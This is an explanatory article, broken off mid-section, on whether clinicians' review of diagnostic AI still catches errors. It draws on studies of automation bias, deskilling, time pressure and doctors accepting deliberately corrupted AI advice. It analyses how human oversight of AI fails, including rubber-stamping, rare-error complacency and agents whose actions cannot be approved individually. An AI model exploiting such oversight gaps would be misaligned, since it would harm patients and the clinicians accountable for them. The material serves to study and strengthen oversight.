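# Human oversight of AI diagnoses: is a clinician's check still a meaningful safeguard?

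## What does it mean for a clinician to oversee an AI diagnosis?

Human oversight of diagnostic AI means that a doctor or other qualified clinician checks an AI system's conclusions about a patient and corrects any errors. Hospitals and practices use these systems to mark suspicious areas on scans, to estimate a patient's risk of getting worse and, more recently, to suggest diagnoses in ordinary language. The usual safeguard is for a clinician to review the output before anyone acts on it. Toro-Tobon (2026) doubts the value of this review in the BMJ essay *Clinician in the loop*, but reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend it.

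The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician's role as shifting from decision-maker to reviewer. Instead of working out a diagnosis or writing a message from scratch, the clinician decides whether to accept, reject or revise one the AI has produced. This protects patients only if people review well and consistently, and AHRQ thinks they sometimes don't.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and early February 2026. It found that 72% used at least one AI tool, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023, and TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* reported this figure. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, said 81% use AI in their practices. However, the survey's own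 chart labels the 81% "any awareness or use", and it includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers.

Most of that use is reading and paperwork. In the survey, 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 30% to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% to document billing codes, charts or visits. Only 17% used it for what the American Medical Association calls assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, so perhaps one US physician in six reviews AI diagnoses as such. These figures are physicians' own reports, which the association did not check against what their employers had installed. The other uses can also affect diagnosis, since a chart summary that omits an abnormal blood test can mislead a physician just as a misread scan can.

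### What the reviewer sees

Diagnostic systems differ in how much they leave for a reviewer to check, and for this purpose they fall into three kinds.

An image classifier is a program that has learned from labelled scans to recognise a particular finding. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that searches head CT scans for acute haemorrhage, a fresh bleed inside the skull. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability that blood is there. The radiologist can look directly at the highlighted region, so a false alarm is fairly easy to check. When the tool misses a bleed, it leaves no mark, and the radiologist has to search the whole scan unaided. Risk scores, such as a percentage chance of sepsis, resemble classifiers but give the reviewer only a number, with no location to check.

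A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and answers questions, proposes diagnoses and drafts plans in natural language. The reviewer sees an argument and can check each reason in it. If the model cites a fever, for example, the clinician can open the chart and see whether the patient had one. But language models also hallucinate, which means they present false statements as fact. A draft might list a penicillin allergy that the patient never reported. Omissions are harder to spot than invented details because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

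An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of steps on its own, such as questioning a patient about symptoms and then entering an order in the record. A clinician who reads an agent's summary of an interview sees only the answers to the questions the agent asked. If the agent never asked about chest pain, the summary will not show that the patient had it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, say that a person cannot approve each action an agent takes on a long task. The same problem arises with systems that talk to patients directly, because no staff member sits in on every conversation.

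The amount of evidence the reviewer has that did not come through the AI decreases from the classifier to the agent. Regulation does not track this difference. Toro-Tobon notes that radiology tools are regulated as medical-device software, while hospitals often build their own emergency-department risk scores without regulation, and the generative AI in primary care is often a general-purpose product that no medical regulator oversees.

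### One case through a review

Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist, a specialist in hormones and glands, who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer.

The clinician's review starts with the AI's output, and it works only if the clinician can detect any error in that output from what they can see. For example, a clinician can catch a wrong call about a cyst if the ultrasound image shows the features that separate cysts from solid nodules, but not if the tool relies on patterns that no human reader can check.

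Next the clinician looks at the evidence. There must be a real chance that they will disagree with the AI, and they need the skill to reach the right answer. In Toro-Tobon's case, the endocrinologist has already formed a judgement from the image. A colleague who saw the red flag first and then looked for something to justify it would provide a much weaker check.

The clinician then decides whether to accept, change or reject the output. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, reports that radiologists who work with one prostate-MRI system can confirm, modify or reject its assessment, and may draw on information about the patient that the algorithm lacks. A clinician who has noticed a discrepancy has to act on it at this step, and the incentives can favor accepting the output. If the endocrinologist accepts the flag, the patient may undergo an unnecessary biopsy.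 Overriding it means extra documentation, a conversation to reassure the patient and a written justification for leaving the nodule alone. If the endocrinologist overrides the flag and the tool turns out to be right, the patient's cancer has gone untreated and the clinician has a legal problem. A doctor who is fairly sure the nodule is a cyst might therefore order the biopsy anyway.

The clinician's signature comes last. In radiology, the edited report usually enters the patient's official record at this point, as *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes. Signing assigns responsibility but does not itself catch errors. For the correction to take effect, the record must show the cyst, and any biopsy referral the software has already sent must be withdrawn in time.

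Review stops an error only if all four steps succeed, so their probabilities multiply. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, given that the ones before it have, review stops about two-thirds of errors (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). A single weak step lowers the overall rate even if the other three are reliable.

### In, on and over the loop

The thyroid case has a *human in the loop*, meaning that a clinician must review and approve each AI output before it takes effect. Other arrangements are looser. With a *human on the loop*, the AI acts by itself while people monitor it and step in on flagged cases. With a *human over the loop*, people set the system's goals and review its results in bulk. The first two examples in the table come from *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* by Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), the third from Gaube and colleagues, and the weaknesses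 from Darapaneni and colleagues.

| Arrangement | Clinical example | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A clinician reads an alert that a patient is deteriorating before ordering tests or treatment | Approval by rote when the volume is high |
| On the loop | A model starts outreach or triage, and staff look afterwards at flagged or sampled cases | Fading vigilance; too many alerts |
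| Over the loop | A safety officer tracks whether a scan-reading tool is losing accuracy over the months | Harm to individual patients comes to light late |

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on these terms, argues that the tightest arrangement does not necessarily give the most oversight. It reserves the word *overseer* for someone who has been prepared for the role and can consciously monitor the system and intervene to substantially reduce the risks it creates. Under this definition, a person who only rubber-stamps outputs is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. The paper treats oversight as an on-the-loop role because an overseer can intervene without taking part in every decision. Gaube and colleagues are less strict and count a radiologist's correction of an AI-written report for one patient as real-time oversight. The label matters little for a diagnosis, since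 on either view a clinician can be present without anyone checking the AI's output.

### Names for the errors

*Sensitivity* is the share of diseased patients whom a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. If 100 of 1,000 head CT scans show a bleed, a tool with 90% sensitivity finds 90 of the bleeds and misses 10. If its specificity is 95%, it clears 855 of the 900 healthy patients and raises a false alarm about the other 45. A third of its 135 alarms are then false, which may surprise a clinician who knows only the tool's sensitivity and specificity.

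The reviewer can make two kinds of error. *Overreliance* is accepting AI advice when it is wrong, as when a radiologist signs off a scan with one of the 10 missed bleeds as normal. *Under-reliance* is rejecting the advice when it is right, for example by dismissing a correctly marked bleed as an image artefact. In the thyroid case, the endocrinologist must decide on the biopsy without knowing whether the nodule is a cyst or cancer. Ordering it would be overreliance if the nodule is a cyst, and declining it would be under-reliance if the nodule is cancer.

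Both words describe what happened in a given case, and two further terms name the tendencies behind it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. For example, a doctor reads "no haemorrhage" and glances at the scan instead of searching it. AHRQ associates this bias particularly with time pressure and heavy workloads, and notes that hospitals often bring in AI to relieve those same pressures. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to distrust or override algorithmic advice even when it is known to be more accurate. For example, a physician ignores every sepsis alert after one embarrassing false alarm. Good review lies somewhere between the two. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, calls this calibrated trust.

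Long reliance on automation can also cause *deskilling*, the gradual loss of the ability to do a task unaided. A radiologist who has read scans with AI for years may become worse at reading them without it, and so less able to tell when the AI is wrong.

### What a reviewer needs

In a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that a clinician's involvement counts as meaningful oversight only if four conditions hold. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises these as knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene.

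In the thyroid case, knowledge includes, for example, how often the tool mistakes cysts for tumours and what sort of patients its developers tested it on. Without that, the endocrinologist cannot judge how much weight to give a red flag. Time means enough of the appointment to look at the nodule again. Authority means being able to overrule the tool without first having to persuade a manager, and the ability to intervene means being able to stop the biopsy. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, lists the same four conditions as epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness.

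Other papers list similar conditions. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds one that the four leave out: the clinician must be able to carry on safely when the system is unavailable, partly to guard against deskilling. Even a knowledgeable endoscopist cannot inspect a tool's training data or notice alone that its accuracy is slipping, so the paper would also place duties on developers and hospitals. *Beyond Automation* concludes that a process with a human formally in the loop can still be led by the machine in practice if the clinician lacks the time, authority, training or information to challenge the output.

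These four conditions are plausible, and each addresses a step where the thyroid review could fail. But they are an argument about what review requires, and a hospital could meet all of them and still have reviewers who catch very few errors.

### The question in testable form

Of the errors an AI makes, what share does a clinician's review remove, and what new errors does it add?

The second half matters because reviewers introduce errors as well as correcting them. In the earlier example, the tool made 55 errors on 1,000 CT scans, missing 10 bleeds and raising 45 false alarms. Suppose a radiologist reviews all the scans, finds 5 of the missed bleeds and dismisses 35 of the false alarms. That removes 40 errors, or 73%. But the radiologist also dismisses 4 real bleeds that the tool had marked and suspects a bleed in 18 healthy patients whom it had cleared. These 22 new errors bring the total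 to 37, a third lower than before the review, but the number of missed bleeds has fallen only from 10 to 9. Whether the review was worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a bleed than to raise a false alarm, and a single accuracy figure would not distinguish between the two.

The general rule is short. Let *e* be the share of cases that the AI gets wrong, *r* the share of those errors that review removes, and *a* the share of the AI's correct outputs that review turns into errors. The share of cases still wrong after review is

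*e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*a*,

and review lowers the number of errors only if *re* is greater than *a*(1 − *e*). In the example *r* is 73% and *a* is 2.3%, and review helps. If the tool improved until it erred in only 1% of cases while the radiologist went on exactly as before, the same review would leave about 2.6% of cases wrong and so more than double the errors. Nothing guarantees that *r* and *a* would stay put as the AI improved, in either direction, which is why they have to be measured.

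Counting how often clinicians change what the AI wrote is not enough to measure clinicians' oversight. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that a reviewer who edits very little may have an accurate system or may not be reading closely. A disagreement also does not show who was right. They cite a study in which AI models and human staff extracted quality measures from hospital records. In nearly half of the discrepancies, the AI was correct and the humans were wrong. A proper test therefore has to score the AI's answer and the clinician's separately against a third source, such as a biopsy result, a later scan or an independent panel.

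## Why might clinician review turn into a formality?

Review becomes a formality when clinicians keep signing off but *r*, the share of the AI's errors that their review removes, has fallen close to zero. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, warned against relying on clinicians' vigilance to keep AI safe. Four mechanisms could make review a formality: errors may become too rare to hold a reviewer's attention, clinicians may have too little time in the working day, checking an answer may take as much work as producing it, and clinicians may lose the skill they need to check. Most of the evidence from everyday practice concerns the loss of skill, and the studies disagree. The other three are mainly predictions, though simple arithmetic supports them.

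### Rare errors

AHRQ's brief describes *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor an automated system poorly, especially a highly reliable one. AHRQ expects that clinicians using an AI that seldom errs may become less vigilant over time and miss its few errors. A clinician who has found the last 500 outputs correct has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, so this loss of vigilance need not be laziness.

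Suppose a clinician reviews 100 cases a day at 2 minutes each, and the AI gets one case in 1,000 wrong. The reviewing takes 3 hours and 20 minutes a day, and an error turns up about once in ten working days, so the hospital pays for about 33 hours of checking per error present. If the clinician catches 40% of the errors, it pays for about 83 hours per error caught. In general, with *t* for the time per case and *e* for the AI's error rate,

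checking time per error caught = *t* / (*e* × *r*).

The table applies this to the same clinician at other error rates.

| AI error rate | Errors the clinician meets | Checking per error present | Per error caught, if 40% are caught | Per error caught, if 20% are caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | five a day | 40 minutes | 1.7 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 1% | one a day | 3.3 hours | 8.3 hours | 17 hours |
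| 0.1% | one in 10 days | 33 hours | 83 hours | 167 hours |
| 0.01% | one in 100 days | 333 hours | 833 hours | 1,667 hours |

If clinicians pay less attention as the AI improves, the two effects multiply. If the AI's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% and the clinician's catch rate falls from 40% to 20%, the clinician has to review twenty times as many cases to catch each error, an average of 5,000 instead of 250. Even the 40% may be too high. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, describes a study in which junior clinicians caught only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, an older language model.

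Whether 83 hours of review per caught error is too much depends on how serious the error is. If an hour of a physician's time costs $150, each catch costs about $12,500, which is worth paying for a missed brain bleed but not for a wrong billing code. That figure also leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. If the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time and reviewers catch 40% of its errors, review does net harm once they wrongly change more than about one correct output in 2,500.

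This argument assumes a very accurate AI, and some of the systems that clinicians review are far from that. Ashoo cites a 2026 study of medical assessments by three language models (GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5), in which the rate of evidence support was only 60% to 65%. Someone reviewing text like that would encounter errors often. Newer models may do better, but the idea that rare errors reduce vigilance is still a prediction about accurate systems. AHRQ bases it on research on automation in general and says only that clinicians *may* become less vigilant.

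A direct test would have the same clinicians review AI diagnoses with error rates of 5%, 1% and 0.1%, and compare the share of errors they catch. This would be expensive, because observing 100 errors at the lowest rate would take 100,000 reviews, or more than 3,300 hours of clinicians' time. Evidence is therefore hardest to collect at the lowest error rates, where it matters most to the argument.

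### Too little time

Careful review also takes time. The legal scholar Nicholson Price, whose argument appears in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), warns that modern health care is too rushed for the careful oversight hoped for under current rules, especially where money is short. Toro-Tobon makes a similar point about clinicians already working at the limits of their time and attention, who must oversee the AI as well as look after the patient.

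AI can make the rush worse, because hospitals often buy it to save labour. A radiologist who reads 30 scans a day at ten minutes each spends five hours on them. If the hospital introduces a tool that drafts the reports, and she needs only two minutes to check each one, the 30 scans take an hour. The hospital gains from the other four hours only if it gives her something else to do. If it sends her 150 scans, she is back to five hours, but she can no longer spend more than two minutes on one scan without taking time from the others or working longer. A scan that needs ten minutes uses up the time for four others, and an extra minute on every scan would add two and a half hours to her day.

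The hospital in this example weakened the review without meaning to. It planned its staffing around how long reviews took in the first weeks, when the clinician may have been checking easy cases or checking too fast.

Clinicians have more AI output to deal with than before. ThePrint reports that the share of doctors who use AI daily rose from 10% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, and the share of nurses from 16% to 32%. These figures don't show whether clinicians spend less time on each output. Hospital record systems commonly log when a clinician opens and signs a document, so a hospital could check by comparing review times before and after it raises the caseload.

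This is the easiest of the four mechanisms to reverse, because managers set the schedule. As a short-term remedy, Price proposes that regulators and hospitals give clinicians clear, limited oversight roles that do not crowd out their other duties, and back them with training and continued monitoring. A hospital that did this would save less from the AI than it may have hoped.

### When checking means redoing the work

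Even a clinician with time to spare may find that a proper check removes the reason for using the AI. Ashoo, who is a physician, divides the verification of an AI answer into three steps:

1. **Sources.** Do the cited references exist, and do they contain what the AI claims?
2. **Interpretation.** Has the AI understood them correctly, including their limitations, the patients they excluded and the strength of their evidence?
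3. **Synthesis.** Does the conclusion follow from all the evidence together, and does it suit this patient?

Suppose a language model recommends a particular blood thinner for a 78-year-old with an irregular heartbeat and failing kidneys, and cites three trials. The physician can check the sources by opening the three papers and looking for the results. Checking the interpretation takes longer, because one of the trials may have excluded people with severe kidney disease, and the physician has to read the methods to find out. To check the synthesis, the physician must decide whether the trials together support this drug for someone who may also fall often or take a medicine that interacts with it. Ashoo points out that the final recommendation can be wrong even when every citation is genuine and every sentence is defensible.

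Reading the model's explanation is a poor way to check its diagnosis. A language model generates its explanation in the same way as its answer, and Ashoo cautions against treating the explanation as an accurate record of how the model reached its conclusion. A physician who finds the explanation persuasive still hasn't confirmed the diagnosis.

The timings in this example are invented but plausible. A physician takes 20 minutes to work out a recommendation unaided. Fully checking the AI's recommendation also takes 20 minutes: 3 for the sources, 10 for the interpretation and 7 for the synthesis, so the AI saves no time. If the physician checks only the sources, the AI saves 17 minutes, but any error of interpretation or synthesis goes through, and the patient's record shows the same signature as it would after a full check.

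But checking does not always take this much work. A radiologist can look at a marked bleed on a CT scan in seconds. Specialists can check written advice most easily because they already know much of the evidence, but they also need the advice least. A cardiologist who has read the three trials can do most of the check from memory, while a general practitioner has to start from the beginning.

A hospital could also give up on saving time and use the AI to improve care. Ashoo accepts that AI may help physicians find information, organise evidence or think of a diagnosis they would have overlooked, which can be worthwhile even if the consultation takes just as long. But this use is harder to reconcile with a business case built on faster work. Ashoo also says there is relatively little direct evidence on how well physicians detect errors of synthesis when all the citations are accurate.

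### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced a polyp-detecting AI at the end of 2021. After that, the AI was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

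The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its arrival and the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre to give the doctors time to get used to the tool. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the AI arrived and in 145 of 648 examinations without it (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

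That is a large drop for three months, and there are several reasons to be cautious about it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and nearly doubled the number of diagnostic examinations. Those patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that age and sex do not capture. The study also has no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) thinks some confounding probably remains and notes that the missing withdrawal times could matter a great deal. She also doubts that the result applies to US endoscopists, whose target is a detection rate of 35%.

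In the same study, doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at about the same rate before and after the AI was introduced (0.062 and 0.063 per examination), so the decline seems to concern less threatening growths. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the first period. This could be because the doctors lost skill and the AI only partly made up for it, or because the second group of patients had fewer adenomas.

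A Norwegian trial from June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used an AI detector, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% with the AI and 27.2% afterwards, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That range excludes a fall as steep as the Polish one (0.69) but not a smaller one, and the two studies counted different things.

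Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. On this reading, the Polish endoscopists still knew how to find adenomas but had got used to help and searched less thoroughly on the days without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors become less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when the AI was on.

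A Japanese study fits this explanation less well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 2021 to 2023 at a hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, comparing 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without. As in Poland, the unaided examinations took place while AI was in use in other rooms, but detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Endoscopists who started with high detection rates improved. However, doctors may have improved for other reasons over that time, which could hide a modest loss.

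*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that examinations without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. But the hospital did not assign patients to rooms at random, and the patients in the rooms without AI may already have been sicker. If the letter is right, the harm comes from having the AI on the screen, and it would affect even doctors whose skills have not declined.

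These studies suggest that a rapid and lasting loss of skill is unlikely among experienced doctors, though a temporary drop is possible while they alternate between working with and without AI. The evidence is narrow, however. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. All three studies concern one procedure, and they measured unaided detection. This is only part of a reviewer's work, but an important part, since only an unaided search will find a polyp that the AI has missed.

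ThePrint cites a survey of US healthcare workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Although this is good evidence that clinicians are worried, it is very weak evidence that they are losing skills.

### Doctors who never learn

Unlike experienced endoscopists, students and junior doctors may come to rely on AI before they have learned to do the task themselves. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston hospital, told The New York Times (*Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?*, 2025) that he and others now call this "never-skilling", and that some medical schools have considered banning AI in the first years of training. If he is right, review could decline without any individual doctor getting worse, as doctors who have always relied on AI replace those who once worked without it.

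The Norwegian trial offers a little evidence on whether using AI affects how junior doctors learn. Its seven inexperienced endoscopists, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, found polyps of 5 mm or more in 31.9% of examinations before they had the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. The first and last figures were not significantly different after adjusting for differences between the doctors. So the AI helped them while they used it but had no measurable lasting effect, good or bad. But an average of about 17 months passed between the first and last phases, and one might expect junior doctors to improve in that time anyway. Without a comparison group of juniors who never used the AI, the trial cannot show whether using it made them learn less. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

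AI can also be used for teaching. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths*, a meta-analysis of 12 randomised trials in simulated clinical training, found that AI-assisted teaching worked better than traditional teaching for surgical and other invasive procedures but made no significant difference for assessment and diagnosis. These programs coach the learner, for instance by giving feedback on each attempt. The trials do not cover students who simply copy a diagnosis from an AI. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) says there is little empirical evidence so far that AI will cause widespread deskilling, and there is even less evidence for never-skilling. A proper study would have to follow trainees for years, and many of them would already be reviewing AI diagnoses by the time the results came out.

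### What the critics conclude

Toro-Tobon concludes that the pressures on clinicians prevent the "clinician in the loop" from serving as a failsafe. The arrangement comes from engineering and assumes that one person can care for a patient and reliably detect a complex system's errors at the same time. Toro-Tobon calls this assumption fragile and objects that it shifts responsibility for the AI's safety from the company that built it to the clinician who happens to be using it.

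This is a convincing case against calling review a failsafe, but a weaker one against review itself. A clinician who catches 40% of errors still misses most of them, but if the hospital removes the clinician and changes nothing else, the errors the clinician would have caught also reach patients.

In *Who's really in the loop?*, an essay in *The Lancet*, Abulibdeh (2026) describes human-in-the-loop oversight as more symbolic than protective. Abulibdeh argues that clinicians work under constraints that stop them from questioning AI outputs properly. The essay's other two arguments would apply even to a rested and attentive reviewer. AI can spread existing inequities on a scale that no single doctor could, and a lone reviewer is unlikely to notice harms that fall on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

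Suppose a skin-cancer tool misses 5% of melanomas overall but 20% of those in older women with dark skin. A dermatologist who sees two melanomas a year in that group would encounter a miss every two or three years. Even if she caught it, she would have no reason to think it was part of a pattern. Only someone who looks at results from many clinics together could see that, so reviewing individual cases more carefully would not solve the problem.

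Abulibdeh also argues that the model fits poorly in many low-income and middle-income countries, where clinicians have very large patient loads and little time or diagnostic equipment. Oversight that depends on a clinician always being available is unrealistic there, according to Abulibdeh, and could even increase risk. If a clinic's only doctor has 100 patients a day, a two-minute review of each AI output takes more than three hours. Either the doctor examines fewer patients or the outputs wait for a signature, and in both cases people go without care.

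The critics disagree about what should happen instead. In the long term, Price wants regulators and medical organisations to evaluate AI systems as independent tools that can work without constant supervision by a clinician. Abulibdeh wants the AI to be one input to clinical deliberation, and wants communities to govern these systems and have the power to suspend harmful ones. The disagreement matters most in overloaded clinics. Price's proposal could help patients who would otherwise see nobody, but only if the AI is accurate for those patients in particular. Abulibdeh's point about inequity is a reason to doubt that until someone has tested it.

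### What a clinician adds besides catching errors

Defenders of review reply that clinicians often disagree with an AI for reasons that are missing from its data. In *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?*, Rattan (2025), who writes for an organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes, thinks clinicians may one day introduce more errors than they correct. But he thinks they are still essential today because AI cannot fully understand a patient's values, preferences and circumstances. Clinicians also have to discuss uncertain outcomes and obtain consent. For example, an AI may recommend an operation that is correct given the information it has, but the doctor overrides it because the patient has already said she will refuse the operation.

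This weakens the argument from rarity. An AI with a 0.1% error rate on the recorded facts could still be wrong for many more than 0.1% of patients, leaving the clinician plenty to correct. Rattan gives no figures for how many more. To find out, hospitals would have to record the reason for each override and what happened to the patient. The clinician's advantage may also shrink if AI systems interview patients directly and ask about their preferences, although a patient may not tell a machine what she would tell her doctor.

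The other reply is that signing off makes clinicians accountable, even if they catch few errors. The patient has a named person who must explain the decision, and that person has a reason to refuse a tool they do not trust. The Federation of State Medical Boards takes this position in the 2024 policy that Ashoo quotes, which makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". The Federation acknowledges that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but still holds them responsible.

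Accountability is a good reason to keep a clinician's name on a diagnosis, but a radiologist with two minutes per scan and no say in which software the hospital buys can be held responsible for an error they had little chance to prevent. Abulibdeh argues that current rules place responsibility on individuals and obscure the role of institutions, and would shift liability towards the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

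## How often do clinicians accept wrong AI advice?

Holding clinicians responsible for an AI's errors is fair only if they have a reasonable chance of catching them. Researchers can measure that chance by giving clinicians advice known to be wrong and seeing how much of it ends up in their answers. In the experiments so far, clinicians have accepted a lot of it. Physicians in a study of heart sounds followed about 42% of wrong advice when the AI had failed completely. Junior clinicians in another study missed about 84% of the false statements in an AI's text. The figures differ so much partly because the experiments used different tasks and counted different things.

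### The standard experiment

Many of these studies use *vignettes*, short written descriptions of fictitious patients whose correct diagnosis the researchers know. The researchers randomly assign clinicians to two groups, which diagnose the same patients with an AI's help. One group gets correct advice, while the other gets some advice containing deliberate errors. Because the assignment is random, a large difference in accuracy between the groups most likely comes from the advice.

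That difference combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice, so it doesn't measure how often clinicians accept wrong advice. Suppose 70 out of 100 doctors diagnose a patient correctly without help, 85 do with correct advice, and 60 do with wrong advice. The standard experiment would find a gap of 25 points, of which 15 are the benefit of correct advice and only 10 are the harm of wrong advice. To separate the two, researchers need a third group that works without AI. Even then, the 40 doctors who were wrong after bad advice did not all accept it, because about 30 would have been wrong anyway. To count acceptances, researchers have to check how many doctors gave the particular wrong diagnosis that the AI suggested.

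Results from yes-or-no tasks are easier to interpret. If the AI calls a healthy heart abnormal, a doctor who answers "normal" has rejected the advice, and one who answers "abnormal" has failed to correct the error, whatever the reason.

### Trained physicians and a faulty chatbot

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran the standard experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and published it in *NEJM AI* in April 2026. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. Half of the physicians got the recommendations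 as ChatGPT had written them. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group each participant belonged to. They judged whether the possible diagnoses were accurate, whether the evidence for and against them was appropriate, and whether the proposed next steps were good. The group with correct advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The participants' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

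Both results are averages over six vignettes, but the researchers corrupted the advice in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap in leading diagnoses on the corrupted vignettes was about 29 points, compared with 14 across all six. Also, only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. If the flawed advice had no effect on the others, the gap among those who consulted it was about 41 points. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that the headline figure understates how much wrong advice affected the physicians who read it.

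The trial shows that trained physicians were still vulnerable to automation bias. Ashoo reports that the training made no difference, but the trial could not show that, because every participant had taken the course. They might have done even worse without it. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes only two groups, so there was also no group working without AI. The physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3%, but without that comparison it is unclear whether they did worse than they would have alone or only missed the benefit of good advice.

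### False statements in a plausible text

Finding the mistakes in an AI's chart summary or its answer about a drug is a different task from making a diagnosis. A study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026 tested this task in simulated patient encounters, and junior clinicians found 15.8% of GPT-4o's hallucinations. Ashoo also reports that 13% of the clinicians found no hallucinations in any of the scenarios they evaluated, and that detection was no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

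The second finding is more worrying. These clinicians were as likely to miss a false statement that could seriously harm the patient as they were to miss a trivial one. A low average detection rate would matter less if they had read the dangerous parts of the text more closely than the harmless parts, but apparently they did not.

Suppose an AI's answer contains three false statements, and a clinician has a 15.8% chance of spotting each, independently of the others. The clinician has only about a 0.4% chance of spotting all three, but about a 40% chance of spotting at least one, which may lead them to distrust the rest and read the answer again. If the answer contains only one false statement, the chance of spotting an error falls to 15.8%.

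Finding errors is also not quite the same as rejecting advice. A doctor may miss a false statement about a drug's history and still prescribe the right dose, or notice a doubtful claim and do nothing about it. So the fact that the clinicians missed 84% of false statements doesn't mean they would make the wrong decision 84% of the time. Experienced physicians might also do better.

### An AI that gets steadily worse

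In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI malfunctioning. They asked 48 participants to listen to 40 recorded heart sounds and classify each as normal or abnormal. An AI gave its own answer for every recording. The participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate in testing, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 89%.

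The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves. The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The AI made one mistake in the first block (a false alarm), four in the second and five in the third. In the fourth it was wrong every time, with five false alarms and five missed abnormalities. In that block the researchers also showed the waveform of a different recording from the one being played, which gave participants another clue that something was badly wrong.

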